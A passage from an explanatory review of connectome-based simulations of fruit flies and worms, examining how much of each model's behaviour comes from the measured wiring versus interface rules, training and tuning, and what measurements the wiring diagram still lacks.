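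The body did better with the odour-based steering rule switched off and the smell neurons active. Activating either the left or the right DNa01, another steering neuron, now turned the fly towards the correct side. Only the right DNa02 clearly did so, and activating both DNa02 neurons made the fly walk faster, whereas a real fly slows down. The model cannot show the effect of the neurons that make flies walk backwards, because its output rule can only produce forward steps.

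Minnick and colleagues found that a pathway generally works if it supplies about 2% or more of its target's input synapses. The visual neurons called LPLC2 supply 6.5% of the input to the giant fibre, which triggers the escape jump, and made it fire 45 times a second. LC4 neurons, which supply 2.2%, had no effect on the giant fibre when they fired 40 times a second but did affect it at 80. Seven pathways that supply 0.03% or less all failed. The giant fibre's connection to the jump motor neuron also failed. The map lacks the gap junctions there, and the chemical synapses supply only 0.5% of the motor neuron's input.

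The model's equations suggest that this rule is less general than it sounds. As noted earlier, 51 synapses each carrying 100 spikes a second keep a neuron's average voltage at threshold. The same holds for any $n$ synapses that each carry $r$ spikes a second, provided that

$$
n\,r\approx5{,}100
$$

Each of the two MN9 neurons has about 2,300 input synapses. Two percent of these is 46, and each would have to carry about 110 spikes a second, which is a plausible rate. But 0.03% is less than one synapse, which could never carry enough spikes. If a neuron had ten times as many inputs, 2% would be 460 synapses, and 11 spikes a second through each would suffice. Because the model depends on the number of synapses rather than their share, the 2% figure holds only for targets of roughly this size. Minnick and colleagues say it also depends on the published synaptic weight and threshold. They predict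 that the rule will hold in living flies, which experimenters could test.

The smell pathway failed in a different way. As described earlier, 68% of the simulated Kenyon cells were active, compared with 5 to 10% in a fly. Most of this excess activity had little to do with odours. After a weak input started it, 67% of the cells kept firing when the input stopped, because two groups of neurons at an earlier stage excited each other in a loop.

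A sign error made this worse. In the fly, the two APL neurons, one on each side of the brain, release GABA and keep the number of active Kenyon cells low. The transmitter-prediction software classified them as releasing acetylcholine, so the model treated them as excitatory, even though the connectome's table lists GABA as verified. Minnick and colleagues kept the wrong sign in the main experiments to test the connectome exactly as read. Correcting it in a separate run reduced the share of active cells only to 42%. Reaching a realistic level required weakening the synapses of the excitatory neurons in the loop, as described earlier.

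### Finding odours

Minnick and colleagues then placed 20 simulated flies, which differed only in their random input and starting conditions, in nine arenas with 32 odour sources and various walls. They compared the real wiring with a rewired control in which every neuron kept the number and signs of its connections but got random partners. In a third version, they disconnected the mushroom body.

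| Controller | Sources reached, out of 32 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.25 | 95% |
| Rewired connections | 5.80 | 18% |
| Mushroom body disconnected | 3.45 | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 | 7% |

They also recorded the leg commands from successful runs and replayed them with the fly starting 30 degrees away from its original direction, ignoring the network's output. The flies reached 2% of the sources, compared with 94% when they started in the same rotated direction with their senses connected. This shows that navigation in these arenas needs feedback, but commands replayed from any controller would probably fail too. A fly has to come within 2.5 millimetres of a source to reach it, and one that walks straight but 30 degrees off course gets no closer than 12.5 millimetres to a source 25 millimetres away.

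The output rule uses $L$ and $R$ directly to determine which side smells stronger, so the gap between 95% and 18% doesn't establish that the real wiring can navigate. For steering by smell, the network supplies only the valence $v$, which hardly needs to change during a run. The mushroom body's output was between 153.7 and 154.9 spikes per step in all 180 runs with the real wiring.

With the real wiring, $v$ averages 1.41. When $e$ is close to 1, the formula gives $1-0.8\times1.41$, which is below the limit of 0.3, so the strides on one side shrink to 30% of their normal length and the fly turns sharply. In the rewired network, $v$ averages only 0.11, so the strides shrink by at most 9% and the fly barely turns.

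Minnick and colleagues tested this explanation by fixing the valence by hand in another arena, which had three sources behind a wall:

| Network | Valence | Sources reached, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | From the network | 3.00 |
| Real wiring | Fixed at 0 | 0.00 |
| Mushroom body disconnected | From the network | 0.00 |
| Mushroom body disconnected | Fixed at 1.44 | 3.00 |
| Rewired connections | From the network | 0.10 |
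| Rewired connections | Fixed at 1.44 | 2.55 |

A constant could therefore fully replace the mushroom body, and a scrambled nervous system with the same constant found 85% of the sources, so the interface rules produce most of the navigation. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that the rule computes the turn, but conclude that "the navigation comes from the measured wiring". The results better support the narrower conclusion that the real wiring carries a strong signal from the smell neurons to the mushroom body's output, and random wiring doesn't.

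Even the size of that signal is hard to interpret, because the self-sustaining loop behind the unrealistic Kenyon cell activity probably increases it. Dividing by 37.35 also favours the real wiring, because Minnick and colleagues calculated that number from the real network's activity to bring its valence close to 1.44. They recalculated it as 25.22 when they weakened the loop's synapses, but kept 37.35 for the rewired networks. Dividing by a number about 13 times smaller would have raised the rewired networks' average valence to 1.44 as well. Many of them might then have found the odours, although with so few spikes their valence could vary too much from step to step for reliable steering.

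The network has more influence on the rest of the behaviour. Its leg motor neurons set the stride length, and rewiring reduced their firing by about a third. The DNa02 neurons can determine which way the fly turns near a wall, though the output rule detects the wall and produces the turn. When Minnick and colleagues removed a random 20% of the neurons, the flies still found 2.5 of the three sources, but removing the 1% with the most synapses almost stopped their legs.

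### Learning to avoid an odour

Minnick and colleagues added a learning rule similar to the one Asis used, in which a simulated dopamine signal weakens the synapses from active Kenyon cells onto the mushroom body's output neurons. The rule applies to 8,377 connections in the regions where flies store memories of unpleasant odours. The simulated flies trained for six episodes of six seconds each, with the odour and the dopamine signal present together.

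Before training, the neurons that promote approach fired 103 spikes per step and those that promote avoidance fired 50, giving a valence of 1.4. Training reduced the approach neurons' count to 37 but barely changed the avoidance neurons' count, which was 49, so the valence fell to about −0.3. All 20 flies reached the odour source before training, and none did afterwards. They turned away and came no closer than about 20 millimetres in a typical run.

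In the unmodified network, however, the flies had not learned anything about the odour. A second group received the dopamine signal without the odour and avoided the source just as strongly, because most Kenyon cells were active all the time and the learning rule weakened their synapses anyway. With the loop weakened, few Kenyon cells fired without an odour. None of the flies trained with odour and dopamine together then reached the source, while all 20 that had received only dopamine did. Learning a specific association thus required a correction that the connectome does not supply. It did not require a sparse odour code, since 68% of the Kenyon cells still fired when the odour was present in the arena.

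The reversal also depends on the rule that converts the output neurons' spikes into a valence. Minnick and colleagues labelled each output neuron as promoting approach or avoidance according to its transmitter, based on earlier experiments in which activating such neurons attracted or repelled flies. When they simply added up the spikes of all the output neurons, the valence could not become negative. With that rule and learning allowed at all 15,523 connections between Kenyon cells and output neurons, 19 of 20 trained flies still walked to the source. When they kept the original labels but allowed learning at all these connections, approach and avoidance weakened together, and most flies walked past the source without turning towards it or away.

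## Tests of whether the wiring explains a model's success

Minnick and colleagues connected their network to a simulated body through two fixed rules, so they could test what the rules and the wiring each contributed. A trained interface can contribute much more than fixed rules, and its contribution is harder to see. Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington demonstrated this in *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) by deliberately pairing a fly's body with a worm's connectome and training the model to walk.

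### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

The researchers simulated the worm's 302 neurons, using synapse counts as connection strengths and each neuron's transmitter to determine whether its connections were excitatory or inhibitory. The simulated fly has 148 sensors that measure the angles of its legs and body and how fast those angles change. The researchers connected these sensors to the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random, so a signal from a leg joint might reach a neuron that detects smells. An artificial neural network called a decoder converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 leg actuators. The researchers trained the decoder with deep reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error, until the legs moved like those of real flies.

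The trained fly walked with realistic joint angles and leg coordination. Yet worms have no legs, and a fly has more leg motor neurons than a worm has neurons in total.

All the learning happened in the decoder. The worm network and its inputs never changed, so the network only had to provide signals that varied as the legs moved. A rhythmic movement requires very few of them. Suppose one motor neuron's activity follows $\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the phase of the step, and another runs 60 degrees ahead of it. The decoder can combine them into a signal that runs 90 degrees ahead:

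$$
\cos\theta = 1.155\,\sin(\theta+60^\circ)-0.577\,\sin\theta
$$

It can then add $\sin\theta$ and $\cos\theta$ in different proportions to produce a smooth oscillation of any size and timing, and so drive any leg. The worm's neurons supplied signals at the stepping frequency because the fly's leg sensors drove them through the same cycle at every step.

A reservoir computer is a fixed network with a trained output. According to *fly connectome*, an ESA page about using the fly's wiring in this way, the size and sparsity of such a network matter much more than exactly which units connect.

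Brunton and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning fits behaviour so well that it can succeed even when the modeller's biological assumptions are wrong. They also conclude that even an accurate brain model in an accurate body model is meaningless if the interface between them is unrealistic.

The journal eLife published three reviews with the preprint. All three reviewers accepted the sphinx as a warning, and one wanted to extend it to every model with many fitted parameters. They mostly criticized the lack of controls. Brunton and colleagues state that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well, but they did not try one. Two reviewers pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the decoder might have used a real rhythm-generating circuit. One of them therefore doubted that the model was "scientifically meaningless" and suspected that a worm's connectome would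 do worse at a task such as visual navigation.

The same reviewer asked how the researchers would have recognised a useless model if they had put a fly's connectome in it. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that one test would be to connect the neurons at random and see whether the model still produces the behaviour.

### What a scramble preserves

The simplest way to scramble the wiring is to keep the number of connections but place them at random. Real wiring can outperform this scrambled version merely because some real neurons have far more connections than others. A stricter method swaps the targets of two connections. If A connects to B and C connects to D, the swap connects A to D and C to B. Repeated swaps give neurons new partners while preserving each neuron's number of inputs and outputs. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed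 Cognitive Tasks* (2026) lists the features this alters, including two-way connections, small recurring patterns, the paths through the network and its division into communities. Modellers can restrict the swaps to preserve some of these features.

| What the scramble keeps | Where an advantage for the real wiring could come from |
|---|---|
| Total number of connections | Almost anything, including a few highly connected neurons |
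| Each neuron's number of inputs and outputs | The choice of partners |
| The same, plus the number of connections between cell classes | The choice of partners within each class |
| The same as the second row, plus every connection leaving the senses or entering motor neurons | The wiring in between |

In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared real and scrambled wiring in a trained controller called FlyGM. They took the connections from FlyWire and fixed their strengths at the signed synapse counts. Training set everything else: an encoder that compresses 1,253 sensory readings into 32 numbers, the rule by which neurons update their activity, some adjustable numbers for each neuron, and a decoder that drives 59 actuators. FlyGM first learned to imitate a conventional walking controller and then improved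 through reinforcement learning.

The simulated fly walked at 3 centimetres a second, either straight ahead or while turning at 7 radians a second, and the researchers measured the error in its orientation:

| Network | Error when straight | Error when turning |
|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring with signed synapse counts (FlyGM) | 5.6° | 8.3° |
| Fly wiring with all connections equal | 5.9° | 11.0° |
| Rewired, keeping each neuron's number of inputs and outputs | 7.8° | 13.6° |
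| Random connections | 11.3° | 125.4° |
| Conventional layered network | 7.2° | 13.9° |

The main comparison is uneven because FlyGM's connection strengths came from signed synapse counts, while every connection in the rewired and random networks had the same strength. The second row is fairer because the fly's wiring also has equal strengths there. It keeps most of its advantage over the rewired network in straight walking, but only about half of it in turning. Nobody trained a rewired network with signed synapse counts, so we cannot tell whether the counts helped because they were assigned to the right connections.

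The result is still good evidence that this wiring can help a controller learn, but weak evidence about how a fly walks. Each model neuron holds 32 numbers and updates them by a learned rule, which no real neuron does. Jin and colleagues also treated glutamate as excitatory, the assumption that ruined the bitter-taste predictions of Shiu and colleagues' brain model.

Scrambling can also give a network abilities the real one lacks. Suppose a smell neuron connects to an interneuron, and another interneuron connects to a descending neuron. Exchanging the two targets connects the smell neuron directly to the descending neuron. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (Park, 2026) found that two standard scrambles sent nearly 11% of smell neurons' output directly to descending neurons, compared with 0.012% in a compressed version of the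 fly connectome.

Park evolved simulated foragers with each kind of wiring for 600 generations. By the end, those with the standard scrambles had overtaken those with the fly's wiring by about 0.2 points of fitness. When Park preserved every connection leading from the senses or into the descending neurons and scrambled only the rest, the average difference was 0.07 points or less. Adding direct smell connections to the fly's wiring raised its fitness by 0.44 points, with gains in all ten runs. The standard scrambles did better mainly because they created a shortcut that happened to suit the task. Fitness averaged over the whole of evolution, which Park had chosen in advance as the main measure, did not differ detectably among the wirings.

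### Rhythm and coordination

The choice of behaviour matters as much as the choice of scramble. In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated the leg circuits of two male nerve cords without training any connections. They simplified the equations that Pugliese and colleagues had used to find a circuit for the walking rhythm. They left three overall settings free and ran the same search over 132 combinations of them for every network, real or scrambled.

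Many scrambled networks produced a rhythm. In the first nerve cord, 19 of 40 reached a stronger rhythm than the real wiring did. A leg also needs coordination, because the muscles that extend a joint and those that flex it have to take turns. Guan and colleagues measured this over 20 pairs of opposing muscle groups:

$$
S=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{p=1}^{20}G_p\,(-\rho_p)
$$

Here $\rho_p$ is the correlation between the two groups' motor neuron activity, and $G_p$ is 1 if both groups are clearly active and 0 otherwise. Perfect alternation in every pair would give a score of 1. The real wiring scored 0.31, and none of its scrambled versions exceeded 0.15. In the second nerve cord, the real wiring scored 0.17 and the best scrambled version scored 0.08.

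The anatomy suggests why. In the real wiring, but in none of the scrambled networks, neurons that excite one muscle group tend to inhibit the opposing group through an intermediate neuron. When the researchers swapped inputs between opposing groups in the first nerve cord, the score fell to about −0.07, meaning that opposing muscles tended to contract together. Swapping inputs within a group preserved at least 81% of the score.

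This is much stronger evidence than a rhythm would be that the wiring explains the model's success, but the model has no body or sensory feedback, and the result depends on treating glutamate as inhibitory. Scrambled networks can oscillate through other mechanisms, so Pugliese and colleagues' three-neuron circuit may still generate the rhythm in a real fly.

*A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) similarly found that, in the fly larva, scrambled versions of the network that keep the number and strengths of each neuron's connections reproduce its overall response, but that the exact wiring determines where an input goes.

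### How tuning can favour the real wiring

Modellers usually adjust the unmeasured settings until the model with the real wiring works, and then use the same settings for the scrambled version. Liu compared this practice with two alternatives. In a simulation of the mushroom body, the choice reversed the result:

| Protocol | How the settings are chosen | Real wiring minus shuffled wiring |
|---|---|---|
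| Shared tuning | Tuned on the real wiring, then reused for the shuffled wiring | +0.09 |
| Separate tuning | Tuned for each wiring on its own | +0.09 |
| Constrained tuning | Tuned for each wiring, within the range that independent measurements allow | −0.09 |

Comparing a real and a scrambled wiring at settings tuned to the real one can make the real one look better even when the two are equally good. Suppose that at any given setting, each wiring scores 0.9 or 0.7 with equal probability, independently of the other. If a modeller keeps only the settings at which the real wiring scores at least 0.8, the real wiring will score 0.9 at all of them, while the scrambled wiring will average 0.8 and appear worse.

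If the scores follow a bell curve, Liu shows that the size of this bias is

$$
\text{bias}=\sigma\,(1-\rho)\,\frac{\phi(\alpha)}{p}
$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of scores across settings, $\rho$ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores, $p$ is the share of settings that the modeller keeps, and $\phi(\alpha)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off. With a spread of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5, keeping half the settings produces a false advantage of 0.04. Keeping one in ten produces 0.09.

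Liu also measured the bias directly by labelling one scrambled network "real" and comparing it with another scramble of the same kind. The false advantage was only about 0.02 in the mushroom body. In the heading circuit, where fewer settings worked, it reached 0.18, out of the real wiring's apparent advantage of 0.42 over the same kind of scramble.

Selection bias therefore explains little of the mushroom-body result, and tuning each wiring separately did not change it. The reversal depended on which of the odour-encoding Kenyon cells were active. Liu's simulated fly learned 60 odours in sequence, each paired with reward or punishment, and its score is the proportion of these associations it got right at the end. One subtype, α′β′, makes up 17.7% of all Kenyon cells. The real wiring tended to outscore the shuffled wiring when α′β′ cells made up less than 17.7% of the *active* Kenyon cells,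 and to score lower when they made up more. The shuffle mixed the subtypes' outputs, so the shuffled network's score hardly depended on which subtype was active.

Experiments indicate that α′β′ cells are the most excitable subtype, so they should make up more than 17.7% of the active cells. Constrained tuning allows only settings that meet this condition. The other two protocols tended to select lower shares, because the model with the real wiring learned better at those settings.

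Recent imaging gives a more precise figure. About 30% of α′β′ cells respond to an odour, compared with 10% of αβ cells and 7% of γ cells, the other two subtypes. With the cell counts from FlyWire, the α′β′ share of active cells is

$$
\frac{917\times0.30}{917\times0.30+1{,}771\times0.10+2{,}489\times0.07}\approx0.44
$$

At shares around this value, the model with the real wiring learned adequately in only one of 120 combinations of settings, while the shuffled version did so in 34% of them. Real flies learn with their own wiring, so Liu concludes that the model is missing something, not that the wiring is bad. Tuning the model until it worked had hidden this problem.

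Giving every neuron the same properties can also hide the wiring's effect. When Liu removed the differences in excitability between subtypes, only 2 to 8% of the active cells were α′β′. The real wiring performed better than the wiring it was compared with, though the model was not tuned to produce that result.

Training adds another version of the bias. Liu rotated the wiring of Lappalainen and colleagues' visual networks by 180 degrees. A rotated network can in principle detect motion almost as well as the original, as long as its decoder also reverses direction. Yet in all 50 cases, when the rotated network inherited the original's trained parameters, it did worse than a network whose spatial wiring Liu had shuffled. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, found that the connectome network learned motion faster than a random network when both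 started from parameters trained on the connectome, but not when both started from the same random values. Dhiman trained for only five or ten steps, so the result applies only to the very start of learning.

Two of Liu's claims about wiring passed every protocol Liu could apply. In the mushroom body, separate pathways for reward and punishment dopamine improved learning by 0.22 to 0.40. In the heading circuit, with each wiring at its best settings, the real wiring scored 0.88 for holding a direction in the dark, and fully rewired circuits scored below 0.29. No independent measurements were available to constrain the heading circuit's settings, so Liu could test this claim with only two of the three protocols.

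Even a robust advantage for the real wiring can disappear if training is flexible enough. Yad and Nabila describe an earlier experiment in which networks based on the same heading circuit learned their own parameters. The real wiring held a heading more accurately than 24 of 30 rewired versions that kept each neuron's number of inputs and outputs, but 24 was too few to establish an advantage. Liu notes that such training lets scrambled circuits hold a heading without forming a ring. A modeller who wants to know what the wiring contributes should therefore let training set as little of the model as possible.

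### A ladder of tests

The tests in this table differ in how easily a model with the wrong internal causes could pass them. The easiest comes first.

| Test | What a model has to do | Models with at least some success |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Move or act like the animal | The digital sphinx, OpenWorm, BAAIWorm, FlyGM, Eon Systems' fly |
| Held-out activity | Predict neural recordings that the modeller did not use to fit it | Creamer and colleagues' worm model, Lappalainen and colleagues' visual networks |
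| Perturbing single neurons | Predict what happens when an experimenter silences or stimulates a chosen neuron or cell type | Shiu and colleagues' brain model, Pugliese and colleagues' nerve-cord model, Morrison and Young's worm model |
| New conditions | Keep predicting correctly in situations unlike those used to build it | None across a wide range |

Predicting held-out activity is harder than imitating behaviour because the model has to predict hundreds of neurons correctly at once. But as the two-neuron pair showed, a model can match recorded activity and still respond wrongly to an intervention. *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics* (2026) argues that researchers should test a model meant to guide brain stimulation on perturbations they did not use to fit it. *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (2026) points out that a model with the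 wrong structure can still pass if the perturbations are all similar.

The order of these tests is not strict. Shiu and colleagues' model predicts the effects of many perturbations, but its firing rates are probably wrong, so it might predict held-out activity poorly. The visual networks match many recordings but behave less consistently under perturbation. When Dhawan silenced the outputs of the motion-detecting T4 and T5 cells in all 50 networks, the tested response to moving scenes was largely abolished in 40. The other ten could evidently detect much of the motion by another route.

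Every test in the table needs a scrambled or otherwise unrelated network as a control. Dhawan also tested the visual networks on an illusion in which a moving pattern switches between dark and light at each step, which makes flies see it moving backwards. In one version of the test, 37 of the 50 networks responded as if the motion were reversed, as a fly would. So did all ten small and medium-sized conventional image networks that Dhawan trained on the same task, which contain no fly wiring. The 37 visual networks passed a test under new conditions, but the result is no evidence that their wiring was the reason.

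A model doesn't have to pass the harder tests to be useful, as many modellers would point out. An engineer who wants a robot to walk can use FlyGM's architecture if it learns faster, whether or not flies work that way. Shiu and colleagues' model helped experimenters choose which cells to activate and silence, and it would have done so even if every firing rate were wrong. Brunton and colleagues say that models with unrealistic parts can be powerful if they make predictions that experimenters can test, and one of the eLife reviewers worried that readers would take the sphinx as a reason to dismiss the whole field. But usefulness doesn't justify calling a model an upload or an emulation, because that is a claim about internal causes, which lifelike behaviour barely tests.

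Experimenters can also use a model's failure to decide what to measure. Liu checked 52 pairings of a claim about wiring with an unmeasured parameter, and found only two where the parameter's value could change the result from favouring the real wiring to favouring the scrambled wiring. Both involved the share of active Kenyon cells that are α′β′. An experimenter would only have to establish whether this share is below about 15% or above about 22%. Imaging has already put it near 44%, so the next step is to find out how a real fly learns when so many of its active Kenyon cells are α′β′. Liu suggests that the inhibition Kenyon cells receive may differ between subtypes, a difference the model does not include.

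## Measuring what the wiring diagram leaves out

Liu's mushroom-body model points to one quantity worth measuring, but a model of a whole nervous system needs thousands, including synapse strengths and the properties of each cell. Experimenters can look for these quantities by recording or disturbing neurons in living animals, or by labelling molecules in preserved tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the shortage of such data, rather than hardware or algorithms, the main barrier to better models.

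### Disturbing neurons and recording the effects

Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs. This relationship, which they call the neuron's input–output function, gives the neuron's activity from the recent activity of all the cells that affect it, by any route. A modeller who had this function would not need to know which ion channels produce it. A model that joined the functions of all the neurons and muscle cells and connected them to a simulated body should behave like a worm. Haspel and colleagues would count the model as successful only if it reproduced the worm's behaviour, including its variability, under a range of conditions and perturbations.

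The signal propagation atlas described earlier measured the average effect of one neuron on another. Haspel and colleagues also want to know how inputs combine, since two neurons together may have an effect that neither has alone. They suggest the following experiment:

1. Breed worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of making a light-activated protein.
2. Use a microfluidic device, which moves worms through fine liquid channels, to line up ten paralysed worms under one microscope.
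3. Flash a light, which activates whichever neurons have the protein, and record calcium throughout each worm about ten times a second.
4. Identify the neurons by their NeuroPAL colours.
5. Map the wiring and label important molecules in some of the same worms.

Choosing the neurons at random makes the experiment much cheaper because nobody has to aim a laser. With 302 neurons, about 72% of the worms would have one to three light-sensitive neurons, 14% would have more, and 13% would have none and could serve as controls. Haspel and colleagues would also use a chemically controlled channel to quiet the whole nervous system slightly, so that fewer responses arrive through intermediate neurons.

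They estimate the necessary recording time as

$$
T=c^2K\,\Delta t_0
$$

where $\Delta t_0$ is the time needed for a neuron with a single input, which they put at 10 seconds. $K$ is the number of terms needed to describe how a neuron combines its inputs, and $c$ measures how unevenly those inputs vary. With $K$ at 10,000 and $c$ at 3, $T$ is 900,000 seconds. Haspel and colleagues convert this to 250 days, but it is 250 *hours*. With one ten-second trial per worm, that would take 90,000 worms.

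They acknowledge that $K$ is a guess. If a neuron simply added up 30 inputs, $K$ would be 30 and 45 minutes would be enough. They think the true value lies between 1,000 and 100,000, which would require 25 to 2,500 hours.

Disturbing the neurons helps because it lowers the factor $c$. Suppose two input neurons each vary with a variance of 1 and have a correlation of 0.98. They almost always rise and fall together, so a recording shows their joint effect clearly but gives little information about which one is responsible. Their shared variation has a variance of 1.98 and their difference only 0.02, a ratio $c$ of 99. Random stimulation that adds an independent variance of 1 to each neuron changes these variances to 2.98 and 1.02, a ratio of about 3. Because the recording time depends on the square of $c$, this would shorten it about a thousandfold. Haspel and colleagues found the same tendency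 in a simulated network of 100 neurons, where longer recordings improved the predictions somewhat but artificial perturbations improved them dramatically.

The design tests combinations of neurons less thoroughly. Each pair would be light-sensitive together in only about four of the 90,000 worms. Only about 3% of all possible trios would occur in any worm, even though a $K$ of 10,000 is meant to allow for some three-way interactions. Giving each neuron a 1 in 30 chance of being light-sensitive would produce each trio in about three worms, but a typical worm would then have ten light-sensitive neurons, and their effects would be harder to separate.

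Paralysed, partly silenced worms are also in an unusual state, and their input–output functions may differ from those of a worm that is crawling or hungry. Measuring the functions again in every state would multiply the work. Haspel and colleagues would test and refine the model with existing recordings of freely moving worms, which should at least reveal any such differences.

Zanichelli and colleagues reported in September 2025 that the project had not published specific numbers or a funding proposal. Two of its proponents, Boyden and Kording (2025), restated the case in The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*. They argue that existing worm datasets are too small for a whole-worm model, and hard to combine because the wiring, gene expression and activity come from different animals. They want experimenters to collect all three from the same worms. To check the resulting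 model, they would remove an ion channel from it and compare its behaviour with that of a worm genetically edited to lack the same channel.

Rongxin Fang and Kang Shen received a seed grant in 2025 to map neuropeptide signaling, one of the things the wiring diagram leaves out. Stanford's *3D optical reconstruction of whole-brain neuropeptidergic connectome in Caenorhabditis elegans* describes their plan to use light to make individual neurons release neuropeptides, then image gene expression in the same animal to find the cells that responded. This could replace some of the possible peptide connections in Ripoll-Sánchez's network with observed ones, but it would miss peptide signals that change a cell's activity without changing its gene expression.

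### The fly's effectome

Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues made a related proposal for the fruit fly in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*. The connectome shows the paths by which neurons can affect each other, and an effectome would add how strongly they do so. The researchers would activate neurons at random with light, record the responses, and combine them with the connectome to estimate a linear model of the brain.

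Stimulating neurons at random times separates causation from correlation. The timing of the flashes on neuron A is independent of the activity of any other neuron that might drive both A and B, so if B responds to the flashes, A must be affecting B, directly or indirectly.

The connectome lets experimenters concentrate on estimating the connections that exist. A brain of 140,000 neurons has nearly 20 billion possible one-way connections, but its 50 million synapses would make up fewer than 0.3% of them even if each joined a different pair of neurons. Creamer and colleagues' worm model, which shares an author with the effectome proposal, benefited from the same restriction.

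A linear model of the fly would have the same limits as the one for the worm. Haspel and colleagues note that nobody can yet record all of the fly's neurons with their identities known, or stimulate every cell type in turn while recording the whole brain. For now, an effectome is therefore more realistic for selected circuits than for the whole brain.

### How much of a brain experimenters can record

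Microscopes can record about half of the worm's neurons at once and about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish, which has roughly 100,000 neurons. In the mouse, the most anyone has recorded at once is about a million neurons in the cortex, or around 1% of the brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once with single-cell resolution.

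These percentages don't account for recording speed. Zanichelli and colleagues also compare recordings by multiplying the number of neurons by the number of measurements per second, with the rate capped at 200. Atanas and colleagues recorded about 150 neurons in freely moving worms at 1.7 images a second, or 255 measurements a second in total. Recording all of the worm's neurons at 200 images a second would give about 60,000. By this measure, a recording of half the neurons captures 0.4% of the available information. This somewhat understates what the worm recording captures, because most of the worm's neurons use slow, graded signals. But in a fly or a mouse, calcium imaging at a few images a second misses individual spikes.

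Faster methods cover fewer cells or work for less time. Fine electrode probes detect spikes to the millisecond, but only in hundreds or thousands of nearby neurons. Voltage imaging uses proteins whose brightness follows membrane voltage directly. In larval zebrafish, it has approached tens of thousands of neurons at speeds fast enough to show spikes, but only in short recordings. Its signals are weaker than those of calcium sensors, which is a particular problem in worm neurons because their voltage often changes very little. One group recorded voltage in individual neurons of several hundred worms at 20 to 250 images a second, for 30 to 60 seconds each.

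Recording is also harder when an animal moves freely, so experimenters usually hold a fish, fly or mouse still under the microscope. This restricts what the animal can do and changes what it senses. In every species Zanichelli and colleagues examined, the longest recordings last no more than a hundredth of the animal's lifespan. Chemical signals are even harder to measure, because sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of substances that neurons release.

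### Learning from activity alone

With enough recordings, a modeller could ignore wiring and cell properties and train a general-purpose network to predict the worm's activity. Simeon, Venâncio and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Properties for Artificial Neural Network Models of a Small Nervous System*, tested this with eight public datasets from 284 worms that were crawling, immobilised or asleep. No recording covers every neuron, but 247 of the 302 appear in at least one. The researchers converted the recordings to steps of two thirds of a second, trained networks on the first half of each recording, and had them predict each next step in the second half.

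Activity changes little in two thirds of a second, so predicting no change is surprisingly accurate. A linear model reduced the error of that prediction by only 0.2%. Of the more complex networks, only those with a memory of earlier steps beat it.

The error did fall steadily as the researchers added data. For the type of network that improved fastest, the error $E$ depended on the amount of data $D$ roughly as

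$$
E\propto D^{-0.65}
$$

so doubling the data divides the error by $2^{0.65}$, or 1.57. Zanichelli and colleagues used this figure to estimate how much data longer predictions would require. They put the current limit at about 20 steps, or 13 seconds, and set a target of 180 steps, or two minutes. If predicting nine times as far requires an error nine times smaller, the number of doublings is

$$
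\frac{\log 9}{\log 1.57}\approx4.9
$$

and $2^{4.9}$ is about 30. Thirty times the data means some 8,400 worms. At 16 minutes per worm, that is about 2,200 hours of recording.

The result is sensitive to the exponent. Simeon and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.40 for the type of network that improved most slowly, and with that value the same calculation gives 243 times the data, or 69,000 worms.

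A bigger weakness is the assumption that cutting the error ninefold allows predictions nine times as long. Simeon and colleagues measured the error one step ahead, but in a long prediction each step starts from the errors of the last. If the squared error grew by 10% at every step, cutting the initial error ninefold would extend the limit by only 23 steps, from 20 to 43, because $1.1^{23}$ is about 9. Reaching 180 steps would require an initial error about 4 million times smaller and, with the same exponent, 15 billion times the data. Nobody has measured how quickly errors grow in these networks, so the real requirement could lie almost anywhere between the estimates from these two assumptions.

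The error may also stop falling. The networks receive no information about what the worm senses or about neurons missing from the recording, and calcium signals contain noise. If this missing information and noise account for more than 11% of the present error, no amount of similar data can reduce it ninefold.

Part of the measured improvement may come from the way the networks were tested. Simeon and colleagues tested every network on the second halves of recordings from all 284 worms, however few worms it had trained on. Adding worms to the training data therefore also increased the share of test worms that the network had trained on. At 284 worms, that share reaches 100%, so further worms might help less than the trend suggests. Testing on worms left out of training would settle this.

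Simeon and colleagues say that their networks fall short of long-range prediction, and the 8,400-worm estimate is not theirs. Even a network that could predict two minutes ahead would be a simulation rather than an emulation, and it might mispredict the effect of silencing a neuron.

Other modellers simplify the problem. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) notes that learning a model of every neuron is difficult when each experiment records only some of them. It instead uses the recorded activity to infer which behavioural state the worm is in, then predicts its posture from that state.

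### Reading function from structure

Preserved tissue doesn't move, and a microscope can examine it for months. If its molecules revealed how each cell and synapse worked, modellers would need far fewer recordings. Electron microscopy shows few of these molecules, so researchers are turning to expansion microscopy. They soak the tissue in a gel that swells and pulls its contents apart evenly, then label chosen proteins with fluorescent markers. After fifteenfold expansion, a light microscope that can distinguish points 300 nanometres apart can separate points that were originally 20 nanometres apart.

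Researchers have reached about that resolution in mouse cortex, which is enough to trace densely packed neurons while keeping the protein labels. The labels could show which receptors a synapse has, which would indicate its probable sign. They could also show how many receptors there are, which should help predict the synapse's strength. The space at a gap junction would still be too narrow to see, but a label for the channel proteins could mark the junction's position.

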